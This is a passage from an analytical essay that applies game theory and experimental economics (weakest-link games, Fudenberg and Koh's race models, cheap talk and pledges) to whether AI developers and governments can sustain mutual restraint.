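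The students who watched two neighbours did not get this benefit. A neighbour at 7 might have seen that everyone further along was at 7 too, or might have been trying to encourage someone who was still at 1. Deck and Nikiforakis call this "information uncertainty". Seeing part of the group also reduces only modestly the confidence a player needs in the rest. An extra step of effort cost 10 cents and returned 25 cents if everyone else went as high, so it was worthwhile if the chance of that was at least 40%. If the others chose independently, a player who saw nobody had to be about 83% sure of each of the five, while a player who was certain of both neighbours still had to be about 74% sure of each of the other three.

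These hidden choices made groups prone to panic. In one round, all six members of a group had reached an effort level of 7 when one of them lowered theirs with three seconds left. Both neighbours saw this and lowered theirs, and the neighbours' neighbours began to do the same. Four people went from 7 to 1 before time ran out, and only the person furthest away had no time to react. In the second half of the experiment, eight of the ten groups with a partial view had at least one member who reduced their effort in the last ten seconds, after everyone they could see had settled on a higher level. This happened in only two of the ten groups with a full view.

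Two groups never settled on high effort even though their members could see everyone's choices, apparently because one member in each kept lowering their effort shortly before the end of the round. The others could see this happen, but by then they could protect themselves only by lowering their own effort too.

Leng, Friesen and colleagues (2017), in *A minimum effort coordination game experiment in continuous time*, found a less certain benefit. Their players could also change effort freely during a 60-second period. Showing them everyone's choices raised average effort. The lowest effort was also substantially higher, but that difference was not statistically significant. Being free to switch at any moment did not help by itself. Players with limited information rarely managed to raise their effort at the same time.

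The way experimenters pay players may explain some of the difference. Deck and Nikiforakis paid only for the final choice, so going first cost players nothing for most of the round. In continuous-time games, players typically earn money throughout the period, and whoever goes first loses some until the rest follow. Restraint on AI would be more like the continuous-time games, since a company that slows down gives up some progress every month it waits for the others.

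Players may also need assurance that those who have moved up will stay there. Deck and Nikiforakis describe an experiment by Dorsey (1992) in which people could watch one another's contributions to a common fund. Watching raised contributions significantly only if the fund had to reach a set target and nobody could take a contribution back. Because contributions were final in that case, nobody had to worry about others withdrawing in the last few seconds.

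People can sustain cooperation with imperfect information. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma did so even when they received only noisy information about past actions, though they used different strategies from people who saw those actions exactly. But noisy information can make quick reactions harmful. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012) consider firms that cooperate to limit competition. When these firms can react quickly, each gains less by breaking the arrangement, but they may also punish one another after too few unreliable signals. For an AI agreement, a false alarm could have the same effect as the student who lowered their effort with three seconds left.

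### When players move in turn or can wait

If players choose one after another, each can respond to the earlier choices. Suppose one party in the running example commits to restraint where the other can see it. The other now gets 9 by restraining and 7 by racing, so it restrains. The first party can foresee this, which gives it a good reason to commit first. The same reasoning extends to longer sequences, as long as every party sees the earlier choices and trusts them to last. It would not work in a prisoner's dilemma, where the second party would gain by racing after the first had committed to restraint.

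Real parties seldom take turns in a fixed order. *Coordination via delay* (Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger, 2023) studies a weakest-link game with two actions, cooperating and playing safe. In the first stage, each player either plays safe, which is irreversible, or waits. Those who wait learn whether anybody has played safe, and then choose between the two actions. A player loses nothing by waiting, because one who learns that someone else has played safe can still do the same and earn just as much.

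Jin and colleagues argue that waiting is also evidence of what a player plans to do. Someone who intends to play safe whatever happens gains nothing by waiting, and may mislead others into cooperating at a loss. If people would rather not hurt others for no benefit, those who intend to play safe will do so at once. A player who waits therefore probably intends to cooperate, and once everyone has waited, each has reason to expect the others to cooperate.

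Giving groups of four the option to wait significantly increased the number that reached the best outcome, whether the groups stayed together or their members changed. The great majority of players planned to wait and then cooperate if nobody had played safe. Jin and colleagues also found that more than 90% of players in the changing groups avoided hurting others when it cost them nothing to do so. Standard equilibrium analysis had not ruled out a worse result, in which everyone waits and then plays safe.

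Seeing a rival wait would still be useful in an AI race, but it would be weaker evidence of the rival's intentions than it was in this experiment. Here, the safe action paid the same whether or not others cooperated. In the running example, racing is more beneficial if the other party holds back. A party that had already decided to race would therefore have a reason to appear to hold back at first, in the hope that the other party would do so too. Rival governments may also be less reluctant than students to harm each other.

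### Which kind of visibility helps

Groups can fail even when cooperation is visible, but "visible" covers very different conditions. The best-supported way to reduce failure is to let every player see every other player's choice while there is still time to respond. In Deck and Nikiforakis's groups of six, this raised average earnings by 44% compared with a full record alone. The option to wait worked in groups of four for a related reason, since players could respond to a defection before it reduced their earnings. Leng and colleagues' weaker result is a reason to doubt that the benefit would be as large where going first means giving up a lot.

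Seeing everyone's choices afterwards helped groups of four to recover once they had a new reason to try. It made little difference in groups of 14 to 16, and four of the ten groups of six collapsed despite it. There is no comparable evidence that seeing choices as they are made would rescue a group as large as 15. Members would know what the others were doing, but one member could still spoil the result at the last moment.

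In an agreement between two governments, each has only the other to watch, so if its reports are accurate, the main question is how soon it would see a change. Once a third party could spoil the agreement, it also matters how many of the others each government can see. If each of six states inspected only two of the others and kept the findings to itself, they would be in a similar position to the students in the circle. A state might see both of its neighbours complying and still race, because it could not tell what they had seen on their other side. Sharing every report with all six would bring them closer to the groups that could watch everyone, provided the reports arrived before a state that held back had fallen too far behind.

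## How detection delay and distrust can keep a race going

Detection delay can undermine restraint in two ways. A party that stops racing may have to wait for its rival to notice and follow, and a party that secretly speeds up may have a large lead before its rival finds out. The economists Fudenberg and Koh model the first problem in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where firms wait for news that a rival has stopped, and the second in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), where firms can hide a burst of speed. They write about companies, but think both models may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

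At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Taken at face value, Hassabis's answer is what a player in a stag hunt would say. Fudenberg and Koh ask why such players might still fail to cooperate.

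### Why perfect observation limits the race

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms improve their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both firms have stopped, disaster can no longer happen, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

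Early in the race, the hazard rate is low enough that a firm would carry on even if its rival stopped. Later, the firms reach a ceiling, the point where one more step would increase a firm's profits by a smaller percentage than the chance of disaster it would add. From there on, a firm would stop if its rival did.

Suppose both firms reach the ceiling and can see each other perfectly. If one stops, the other sees it at once and has only its own next step to consider, which isn't worth the risk, so it stops too. The first firm can foresee that stopping will end the race, and it prefers that to going on, so neither firm passes the ceiling in any equilibrium. This argument is called backward induction because it starts from the last decision. It also works for larger groups, since each firm that stops knows that the remaining firms will see it, and the last one left prefers to stop.

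The risk of disaster can still be high by the time firms reach the ceiling. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms observe each other perfectly, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 per unit of time. If the firms split the market equally whatever their technology, they stop after about 1.0 unit of time, which implies a 22% chance of disaster. If rivalry is stronger, so that a lead of one unit multiplies a firm's market share relative to its rival's by about 2.7, both firms stop after about 3.5 units in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate. The implied chance of disaster is then 78%.

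### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The delay averages 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival has stopped or is still racing.

This puts the firm that stops first at a disadvantage. Its technology stands still while its rival's advances, and disaster remains possible until the rival finds out and stops too. In the main example, the discount rate r is 0.1, the hazard rate λ is 1, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β of 0.25. The firms are already past the ceiling, because the hazard rate exceeds α. If each firm currently earns 1 per unit of time, the value of its future profits is as follows.

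| What happens | Formula | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| It stops now and its rival never does | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |

If the rival will stop as soon as it gets the news, the value of stopping first is

$$V_S = 0.74 + \frac{\omega}{\omega + 1.35}\,(10 - 0.74).$$

The fraction is the weight that the firm gives to the moment its rival finds out, after allowing for impatience, the risk of disaster and the profits it loses in the meantime. Stopping first is worth as much as racing forever when ω is 1/15, an average delay of 15 units. With a longer delay, neither firm gains by stopping first if each expects the other to race until it hears of a stop, so both keep racing. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, because two firms that expect each other to stop today will both do so. Slow detection therefore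 restores the stag hunt that perfect observation had removed. With an average delay below 15 units, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

Fifteen units is a very long delay. At a hazard rate of 1, a continuing race ends in disaster after one unit on average, so there is only a one in 16 chance that the news arrives in time. A firm would take that gamble because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. In general, the lowest detection rate that rules out an endless race is

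$$\bar{\omega} = \frac{r\alpha}{\lambda - \alpha + \beta}.$$

If firms are less patient, with a discount rate of 0.5, the longest average detection delay they can tolerate falls from 15 units to 3. The limit also falls, to 6 units, if the technology is less dangerous, with a hazard rate of 0.55, because firms then lose less by racing.

Even when detection is fast enough, each firm would rather stop second. At a detection rate of 1, stopping first is worth 4.7, while a firm whose rival has already stopped can expect 6.9 if it races until it learns of the stop. Both firms may therefore keep racing for a while, each hoping the other will stop first. The advantage of stopping second shrinks as detection improves. At a detection rate of 10, the two values are 8.9 and 9.5. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast detection, the firms' expected overshoot of the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion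 to the average delay.

### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop on hearing the news. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a "crazy" firm that never stops, whatever it learns. A government could do the same for ordinary reasons, such as thinking the danger is exaggerated or being confident that it can control the technology.

Trust here means the odds ℓ = *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the rival is willing to stop. Odds of 0.09 mean a probability of about 8%, which is very little trust.

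A firm in doubt has another option, which is to wait for proof by racing until it hears that its rival has stopped. If the rival has in fact already stopped, the value of waiting for proof is

$$V_W = \frac{r+\omega}{r(\omega+r+\lambda-\alpha)} = \frac{0.1+\omega}{0.1(\omega+0.6)}.$$

This is always less than the 10 the firm would get by stopping at once, but it gets closer to 10 as detection speeds up.

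Two willing firms can end the race by stopping together at an agreed moment, without waiting for proof. A firm does its part only if

$$\ell\,(10 - V_W) \ge 1.18 - 0.74.$$

The left side is the loss from waiting if the rival is willing, weighted by trust. The right side is the loss from stopping if the rival never will. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and count on a willing rival to follow when the news arrives. That is worthwhile if

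$$\ell\,(V_S - 1.18) \ge 1.18 - 0.74.$$

Faster detection makes stopping together harder because a firm loses less by waiting for proof. It also makes stopping first more attractive because a willing rival follows sooner. The table shows what each choice is worth at trust odds of 0.09. The columns for stopping together and waiting for proof apply if the firm expects a willing rival to stop now. The last two columns apply if the firm expects even a willing rival to race until it learns that the firm has stopped.

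| Detection rate | Average delay | Stopping together | Waiting for proof | Stopping first | Racing forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When detection is slow, at a rate of 0.3, stopping together is better than waiting, so two willing firms can end the race if each expects the other to stop. They can also end up racing forever. At a rate of 1, each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. But a firm keeps racing while it waits, so if both wait, neither gets that proof. Stopping first isn't worthwhile either, so every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms were willing to stop. At a rate of 2, stopping first is better than racing.

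The changes come at detection rates of about 0.43 and 1.79, or average delays of about 2.3 and 0.56 time units. Between these rates, monitoring is good enough to rule out one way of ending the race but not good enough to make the other worthwhile. The option to wait helped groups cooperate in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, but waiting there did not harm the other players, whereas here it prolongs the danger.

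With these numbers, faster detection can rule out stopping together and leave racing as the sole equilibrium, but only if each firm thinks the other is between about 7% and 12% likely to be willing to stop. If both put the chance at 50%, stopping first is worthwhile at any average delay up to about 7 units, and stopping together remains an equilibrium until the delay falls below about 0.09. Racing is therefore not the only equilibrium at any delay. Governments that had negotiated an agreement would probably put the chance above 12%, although the range would be different with other payoffs.

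Very low trust is a more serious problem because monitoring can't solve it. If each firm thinks the other is less than about 5% likely to be willing, they race forever in every equilibrium of the example, even with instant detection. Above that level, instant detection makes stopping first worthwhile, but willing firms may still keep racing in the hope that the other will stop first. Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper limit on the chance that two willing firms both race forever. With instant detection, this limit is about 30% at trust odds of 0.09 and about 0.2% at odds of 1.

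### When firms can pause and resume

In practice, a government can restart a programme it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that their ceiling no longer holds if firms can restart. The threat to resume could sustain a race beyond the ceiling or lead firms to stop well before it.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed from 0 to 1, which they can change at any moment. A safety line, representing progress in alignment research and in society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's technology is on or below the line. Above it, the hazard rate depends on the distance from the line, and a pause doesn't end the danger until the line catches up. Restraint, which Fudenberg and Koh call "pacing", means advancing along the line at speed *g*.

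The firms' choices depend on two comparisons. If both race instead of both holding back, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its own progress helps it and its rival's hurts it. If one firm slows to speed *g* while the other keeps racing, its profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. Fudenberg and Koh compare these amounts with the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate at which a race starting from the safety line would be worth what it actually is.

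| Effective hazard | Equilibria with perfect observation |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, with no lasting restraint |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and restraint |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Restraint, but not racing |

These results concern strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the safety line, and that remain each firm's best choice from any position. In the lowest range, a firm that races gets at least as much as it would from an even race, whatever its rival does. An even race is better for a firm than joint restraint there, so restraint cannot last. In the highest range, the danger is so great that a leading firm would slow down for a while even if it expected its rival never to.

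The middle range is a stag hunt because the danger is greater than what the firms gain by speeding up together, but not greater than what one firm loses by slowing down alone. Racing remains an equilibrium even though each firm sees every move the other makes. In *Racing to Ruin*, observation was enough to rule out racing because a firm that stopped could never start again, which left the decision to its rival alone. Here, a rival that sees a firm slow down may expect it to speed up again.

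In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate is 3 and *g* is 0.5. The cutoffs are therefore 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. For each unit of current profit, two firms level on the safety line get 0.4 from joint restraint and 0.3448 from racing.

Suppose one firm is on the line and the other is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to speed *g*, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader earns 0.150 in that period. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing, the leader's later payoffs add 0.189, for a total of 0.3396. The leader would have earned 0.3448 by racing from the start, so a leader that expects this response does not slow down.

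If the rival holds back after catching up, the leader gets 0.370. Slowing down therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 0.005 if the rival doesn't hold back in response and raises it by 0.025 if the rival does. The critical belief is then about 17%, far below the 75% of the running example. A short, reversible pause lets the leader find out what a rival will do while risking little, as the students could when they were able to watch one another's choices and still change their own.

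Firms that are too far above the safety line keep racing even under strategies that favour restraint. If they held back, safety would take so long to catch up that they would give up a lot of growth while remaining exposed to disaster.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier because a firm that holds back can advance more quickly. If the hazard rate above the line is always 0.9, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance from the line, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do, because racing firms then pull away from the line slowly and the danger takes a long time to build up.

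### How much delay restraint can survive

Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed delay *L* between building a model and deploying it. During this delay, the firm's rival cannot see the model, and the model produces neither profit nor danger. Each firm now holds to speed *g* as long as its rival appears to do the same, and restrains its rival by threatening to race forever once it sees a breach.

A firm that breaks the agreement can race for *L* units of time before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps because both firms race at the same speed afterwards. This lead grows with the delay, so restraint is possible only up to the delay at which cheating is worth as much as holding back.

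To get a sense of its size, keep the same values and suppose that the hazard rate λ is the same at every distance above the safety line. Cheating is then worth

$$B(L) = \frac{1}{a} - e^{-aL}\left(\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{b}\right), \qquad a = 1.5+\lambda,\quad b = 2+\lambda.$$

Here 1/*b* is the value of cheating if the rival notices at once, and 1/*a* is its value if the rival never notices. Restraint is worth 0.4.

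| Hazard rate above the safety line | Longest delay that permits restraint |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

At a hazard rate of 0.6, a firm above the line would last about 1.7 units of time on average before disaster, and its rival must find out within about a twentieth of that time to deter cheating. At 0.9, the rival has just over half the average time to disaster. At 1.0 or more, a firm has no incentive to cheat even if its rival never finds out, because the danger to the firm outweighs the value of its lead. Faster discovery matters most when the danger is moderate, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could provide it.

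These limits are much tighter than the 15 units in *Racing to Ruin*, but delay has a different effect there. It postpones the benefit of leaving a race that is already very dangerous, whereas here it gives a firm a head start in breaking an agreement that has so far kept both firms safe. A joint stop in *Racing to Ruin* is also worth more than eight times as much as racing, while joint restraint on the safety line is worth only 16% more than racing when the effective hazard is 0.9.

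Racing remains an equilibrium whenever detection takes any time at all, even when the danger is high enough to sustain restraint however long detection takes. The firms start level, so if one races at full speed, the other can't get ahead of it. The racing firm alone then determines the danger. If the other slowed down, it would lose profits without making a disaster any less likely.

The same argument works for firms that are level and can see each other perfectly, so delay is not the reason for this. With perfect observation, Fudenberg and Koh rule out racing above the upper cutoff by requiring a firm's strategy to be its best choice from every position, including those where it is ahead and can reduce the danger by slowing down. For delayed deployment, they ask only whether a firm could gain by choosing a different strategy at the start. Delay does eliminate restraint at moderate levels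 of danger, but removing the delay would not by itself make racing firms hold back.

### What depends on the assumptions

Both models describe two identical firms, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers a leading state and a trailing one. Each has its own threshold for how costly losing control must be before it would join a pause. Firms' cutoffs could also differ in Fudenberg and Koh's example. If one firm's own progress raised its profits at a rate of 3 instead of 2, its lower cutoff would be 1.0. At an effective hazard of 0.9, it would therefore prefer an even race to joint restraint, while its rival would prefer restraint.

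The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more than two parties if everyone can see everyone else, but the results on delay and trust cover only two firms. Delay and distrust would probably both be worse in larger groups. If four rivals each take an average of one unit of time to notice a stop, independently, the last takes about 2.1 units on average. Small doubts about whether each rival would follow also add up, as they do in the weakest-link game.

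The firms also know the hazard rate at every level of technology, which no government does for AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses 15% as an estimate of the risk of a catastrophic outcome, but notes that the studies behind it face significant uncertainty. If one government puts the hazard rate at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, then according to the table of longest delays, a delay of 0.3 is acceptable to the first but too long for the second.

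In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when both firms stop. That may be wrong for AI if people can steal, copy or misuse the systems that already exist. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists at the level the firms have reached. In that case, the firms' reason to stop depends on how quickly the danger is growing, because they bear the existing danger whether they stop or not. A severe but constant danger would give them no reason to stop. In the example where a lead increases a firm's market share, the ceiling would disappear.

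In both models, a firm that holds back keeps earning, even if its rival gets ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and it reaches the opposite conclusion about the effect of danger. A catastrophe would hurt the loser as much as the winner, so its size doesn't affect a player's decision whether to deploy. A higher risk of catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which players deploy a system that they expect to do them more harm than good. Whether greater danger encourages restraint therefore depends partly on how much a player loses by coming second.

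The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about disaster only because it would end their profits. They would find restraint easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else. For some parameter values, the firms can earn more by taking turns racing above the safety line than by holding back, so two companies could keep to such an arrangement and still put everyone in danger.

Finally, safety in the model progresses at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. But AI companies do much of the research on making AI safe, and a company in a hurry may move people and computing power away from it. If that lowered *g* from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example with a constant hazard rate of 0.9, the longest delay that permits restraint would fall from 0.61 to 0.25. Racing would then make a later agreement harder to keep. A slowdown could have the opposite effect if it freed people for safety work, although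 Amodei pointed out that some of that work requires studying more capable models.

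## What talk, pledges and binding commitments add

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's models, two firms can end a race by both stopping at an agreed moment. Real firms or governments would have to talk to agree on that moment. Economists call messages "cheap talk" if they are free to send and bind nobody. A government's statement that it favours restraint is close to cheap talk, since the government can make it and keep racing. Whether such statements help depends partly on what a party that plans to race would gain by making them.

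### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an agreement to cooperate may convey nothing about what the players will do. In the running example (R = 9, T = 7, P = 6, S = 0), a party that has decided to race gets 7 if the other holds back and 6 if the other races. It wants the other to hold back, so it promises to hold back too. A party that means to hold back makes the same promise, so the listener learns nothing from it.

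The objection depends on whether T is greater than P.

| Payoffs from racing | What a party that plans to race wants the other to do | Its reason to promise restraint falsely |
|---|---|---|
| T = 7, P = 6 | Restrain | It gains 1 if the other believes it |
| T = 6, P = 6 | It doesn't care | None |
| T = 5, P = 6 | Race | None, because it would lose 1 |

An AI race most likely belongs in the top row, because a party that races would usually rather have no competition.

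In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of a message. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to do as promised. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true. In the running example, a promise of restraint is self-committing, because a party that is believed gets 9 by restraining and 7 by racing. It is not self-signalling, because a party that plans to race also wants to be believed. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint has neither property.

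Farrell and Rabin thought Aumann's argument had force but suspected that talk would still do "a good deal" to bring players to the stag hunt. Farrell had pointed out earlier that the order of decisions matters. Aumann is right that a party's words are worthless if it decides to race before choosing them. But a party may speak first and decide afterwards. In the running example, it then does best to keep its promise if it thinks there is at least a 75% chance that the other party believed it and will restrain. The other party can work this out too, so it has some reason to believe the promise.

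This reasoning doesn't rule out failure. If everyone ignores messages, nobody has a reason to choose them carefully, so ignoring them makes sense. Farrell and Rabin think people who share a language rarely behave like this. Listeners start from what the words ordinarily mean, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

### Promises between two players

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross tested messages in *Communication in coordination games* (1992), using the plain stag hunt described earlier, in which the safe action paid the same whatever the other player did. A player who planned to play safe therefore had nothing to gain by lying. Without messages, pairs never reached the better equilibrium in the last 11 of 22 rounds. They reached it 53% of the time when one player could announce an intention, and 90% of the time when both could. One-way messages may have worked less well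 because only the listener gets any assurance about what the other player will do.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, changed the payoffs to test Aumann's objection. In their main experiment, 160 people at the University of Manchester played ten rounds, each with a different partner. In the sessions with messages, both players announced their intentions at the same time and then chose. Mutual cooperation always paid 1,000 and cooperating alone paid 0.

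| Payoff for playing safe against a cooperator | Payoff if both play safe | Critical belief | Times both promised to cooperate | Times both then did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 800 | 0.80 | 148 of 200 | 137 (93%) |
| 900 | 700 | 0.88 | 130 of 200 | 32 (25%) |
| 700 | 900 | 0.75 | 25 of 100 | 18 (72%) |

Aumann's objection applies only to the game in the middle row, where most joint promises failed. The critical belief was also slightly higher in that game, but this probably explains little, because players did about equally badly in the first two games when they could not send messages.

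In the bottom row's game, players had every reason to be honest, yet about half of their announcements were of the safe action, and most pairs ended up playing safe. Clark and colleagues suspect that 900 was too close to 1,000 to make the better equilibrium worth the risk. Governments that saw little difference between both holding back and both racing might likewise use honest talks to confirm that they would both race.

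Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, used payoffs to which Aumann's objection also applies and got almost the opposite result. People in Barcelona played ten rounds in changing pairs. Mutual cooperation paid 90, mutual safe play paid 70, and playing safe against a cooperator paid 80. Cooperating alone paid 50, 10 or 0, depending on the session, so the critical belief ranged from 0.67 to 0.88. One player in each pair wrote down an intended action, and then both chose.

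| Condition | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises that senders kept | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | – | 16% |
| Message first, then action | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Action first, then message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 79% | 10% | 2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, these people were quite willing to break a written promise when they gained by it. They kept their promises in the stag hunt, probably because they expected the other player to believe them.

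Promises became much less reliable when senders had to choose their action before writing the message and everyone knew this. Two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time, two nearly stopped cooperating, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. On Charness's strictest statistical test, these groups did not differ significantly from groups without messages. Devetag and Ortmann count Charness's experiment as evidence for Aumann, but only the sessions in which the action came first support him.

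Charness also tried the middle game from Manchester. With one-way written messages, both players cooperated 84% of the time, so the payoffs alone cannot explain why promises failed in Manchester. Simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret, people may take a handwritten promise more seriously than one on a screen, or students in Barcelona may have expected more of each other.

Whether a government makes a pledge before or after it decides what to build may matter for AI. A pledge made while it is still deciding could influence its own choice as well as its rival's. If it promises restraint after paying for the data centres, listeners have more reason to ask whether it had already decided.

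It is also hard to predict whether letting both sides speak will help. Ellingsen and Östling (2009), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, model inexperienced players who reason only a limited number of steps about each other. In symmetric games with two players and two actions, one-way messages never make an equilibrium less likely, though they sometimes lower average payoffs. Letting the other player send messages too raises payoffs further in some games and does harm in others.

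### Messages and advice in larger groups

When several people each announce a plan, the plans may conflict, and one broken promise can ruin the result for everybody. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, tested such messages in groups of nine, using van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs. Before each of eight rounds, every player sent a number from 1 to 7 for the effort they intended to make, and everyone saw how many people had sent each number. After the round, players learned only their own earnings and the group's lowest or median choice.

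| Game | Groups without messages in which most players ended at 7 | Groups with messages in which most players ended at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest effort counts | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median effort counts | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

In the weakest-link game, average earnings rose from $4.44 to $7.60, out of a possible $10.40. The count of successful groups somewhat overstates their success, because it requires only a majority to choose an effort of 7, while the lowest effort in the group determines the result. Only one of the nine groups earned the maximum in every round.

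Messages hardly affected the first round of the weakest-link game, where about 80% of players chose 7 with or without them, but they made a difference in later rounds. In three of the four groups without messages, a single player chose 1 in the first round and effort soon fell. Groups that could talk before every round had a chance to reassure each other after a bad result.

Talk could also become unreliable. One of the two groups that failed despite messages sank to the lowest effort, and the other settled around 4 and 5. In these groups, many players announced 7 but chose a lower effort, while others announced the lowest effort and chose it. After a few such rounds, an announcement of 7 was poor evidence of what anyone would choose.

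Advice from earlier players can also help. In *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher, 2009), groups played a weakest-link game and then left advice for the people who replaced them. Good advice worked reliably only if everyone received it and the experimenter read it aloud, which made it common knowledge. Giving everyone the same written advice was not enough, because players could not be sure that the others had read it or taken it seriously.

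A later experiment did not find this difference. Devetag and Ortmann report that when the experimenters recommended the cooperative action in a stag hunt, people followed the recommendation whether or not it was fully common knowledge. That game was easier because it had only two players and a critical belief of 0.57, and people may also trust a recommendation from an experimenter more than one from a stranger. An AI agreement among several states looks more like the harder case, so a joint public statement should help more than the same assurances in separate private letters.

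### When only one side knows the game

In the experiments described so far, both players knew whether they were in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A government may not know which of these games it is in with its rival. McDaniel (2011), in *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, studied a simple version of this problem with 150 people at Appalachian State University. One player in each pair knew which game they were playing, and the other knew only that one of the two games was 70% likely.

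Players chose whether to enter a market, which corresponds to racing, or stay out, which corresponds to restraint. Each player earned 4 if both held back and 2 if both raced. A player who held back alone earned 0. A player who raced alone earned 6 in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, that player earned 3 in some sessions and 1 in others, which made the critical belief 0.67 or 0.4, respectively. Pairs stayed together for 16 rounds and swapped roles every four. In about half of the pairs, the informed player could send a one-word message before both chose.

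| Payoff for racing alone in the stag hunt | Game that the uninformed player thought 70% likely | Both restrained, without messages | Both restrained, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stag hunt | 42% | 32% |
| 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | 25% | 16% |
| 1 | Stag hunt | 35% | 85% |
| 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | 6% | 68% |

Messages helped a great deal when the payoff for racing alone in the stag hunt was 1, but not at all when it was 3. The uninformed player's expected payoffs suggest why. Suppose the stag hunt is 70% likely, and the informed player restrains in every stag hunt and races in every prisoner's dilemma. The uninformed player then expects 2.8 from restraint. The expected payoff from racing is only 1.3 if racing alone in the stag hunt yields 1, but 2.7 if it yields 3. When it yields 3, a slight doubt about the message is enough to make racing the better choice.

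The 68% in the bottom row is surprising because both players should race in a one-round game if the prisoner's dilemma is that likely. Keeping the same partner probably made restraint worthwhile. When the game was a prisoner's dilemma, informed players in these sessions announced restraint 87% of the time and chose it 67% of the time. They used messages more to build cooperation than to exploit the other player.

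McDaniel could not tell which of two features made messages effective in the easier stag hunt. Restraint was risk-dominant, and a player who planned to race had no reason to lie, because racing alone earned less than racing together. The problem is harder for governments in another way, because both players in this experiment faced the same payoffs, while Washington and Beijing may each be unsure how the other values a lead.

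### Promises that cost something to break

A promise is more informative if breaking it would hurt the party that made it. Farrell and Rabin note that a proposal to cooperate can be self-signalling if a player who makes it and then cheats ends up sufficiently worse off than one who never proposed cooperation.

In the running example, suppose a party incurs a penalty *k* if it promises restraint and then races while the other restrains. A party that plans to race gets 6 if it says so and the other races too, or 7 − *k* if it promises restraint and the other restrains. A penalty above 1, the difference between T and P, therefore removes the reason to lie. If outsiders would discover the breach only half the time, the penalty has to be above 2.

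Such a penalty also makes racing alone slightly less attractive. A penalty of 2 that is certain to be imposed lowers the critical belief from 0.75 to 0.6, but restraint becomes risk-dominant only if the penalty is above 4. A modest penalty may therefore help more by making promises believable than by changing the payoffs.

If T is 11, the parties start in a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty above 2 for breaking a promise is then enough to make a party keep it when it is sure the other will restrain. But a party that plans to race would rather admit it only if the penalty is above 5. With a penalty of 3, the game is a stag hunt, but a party that plans to race would still rather promise restraint, so Aumann's objection applies in full.

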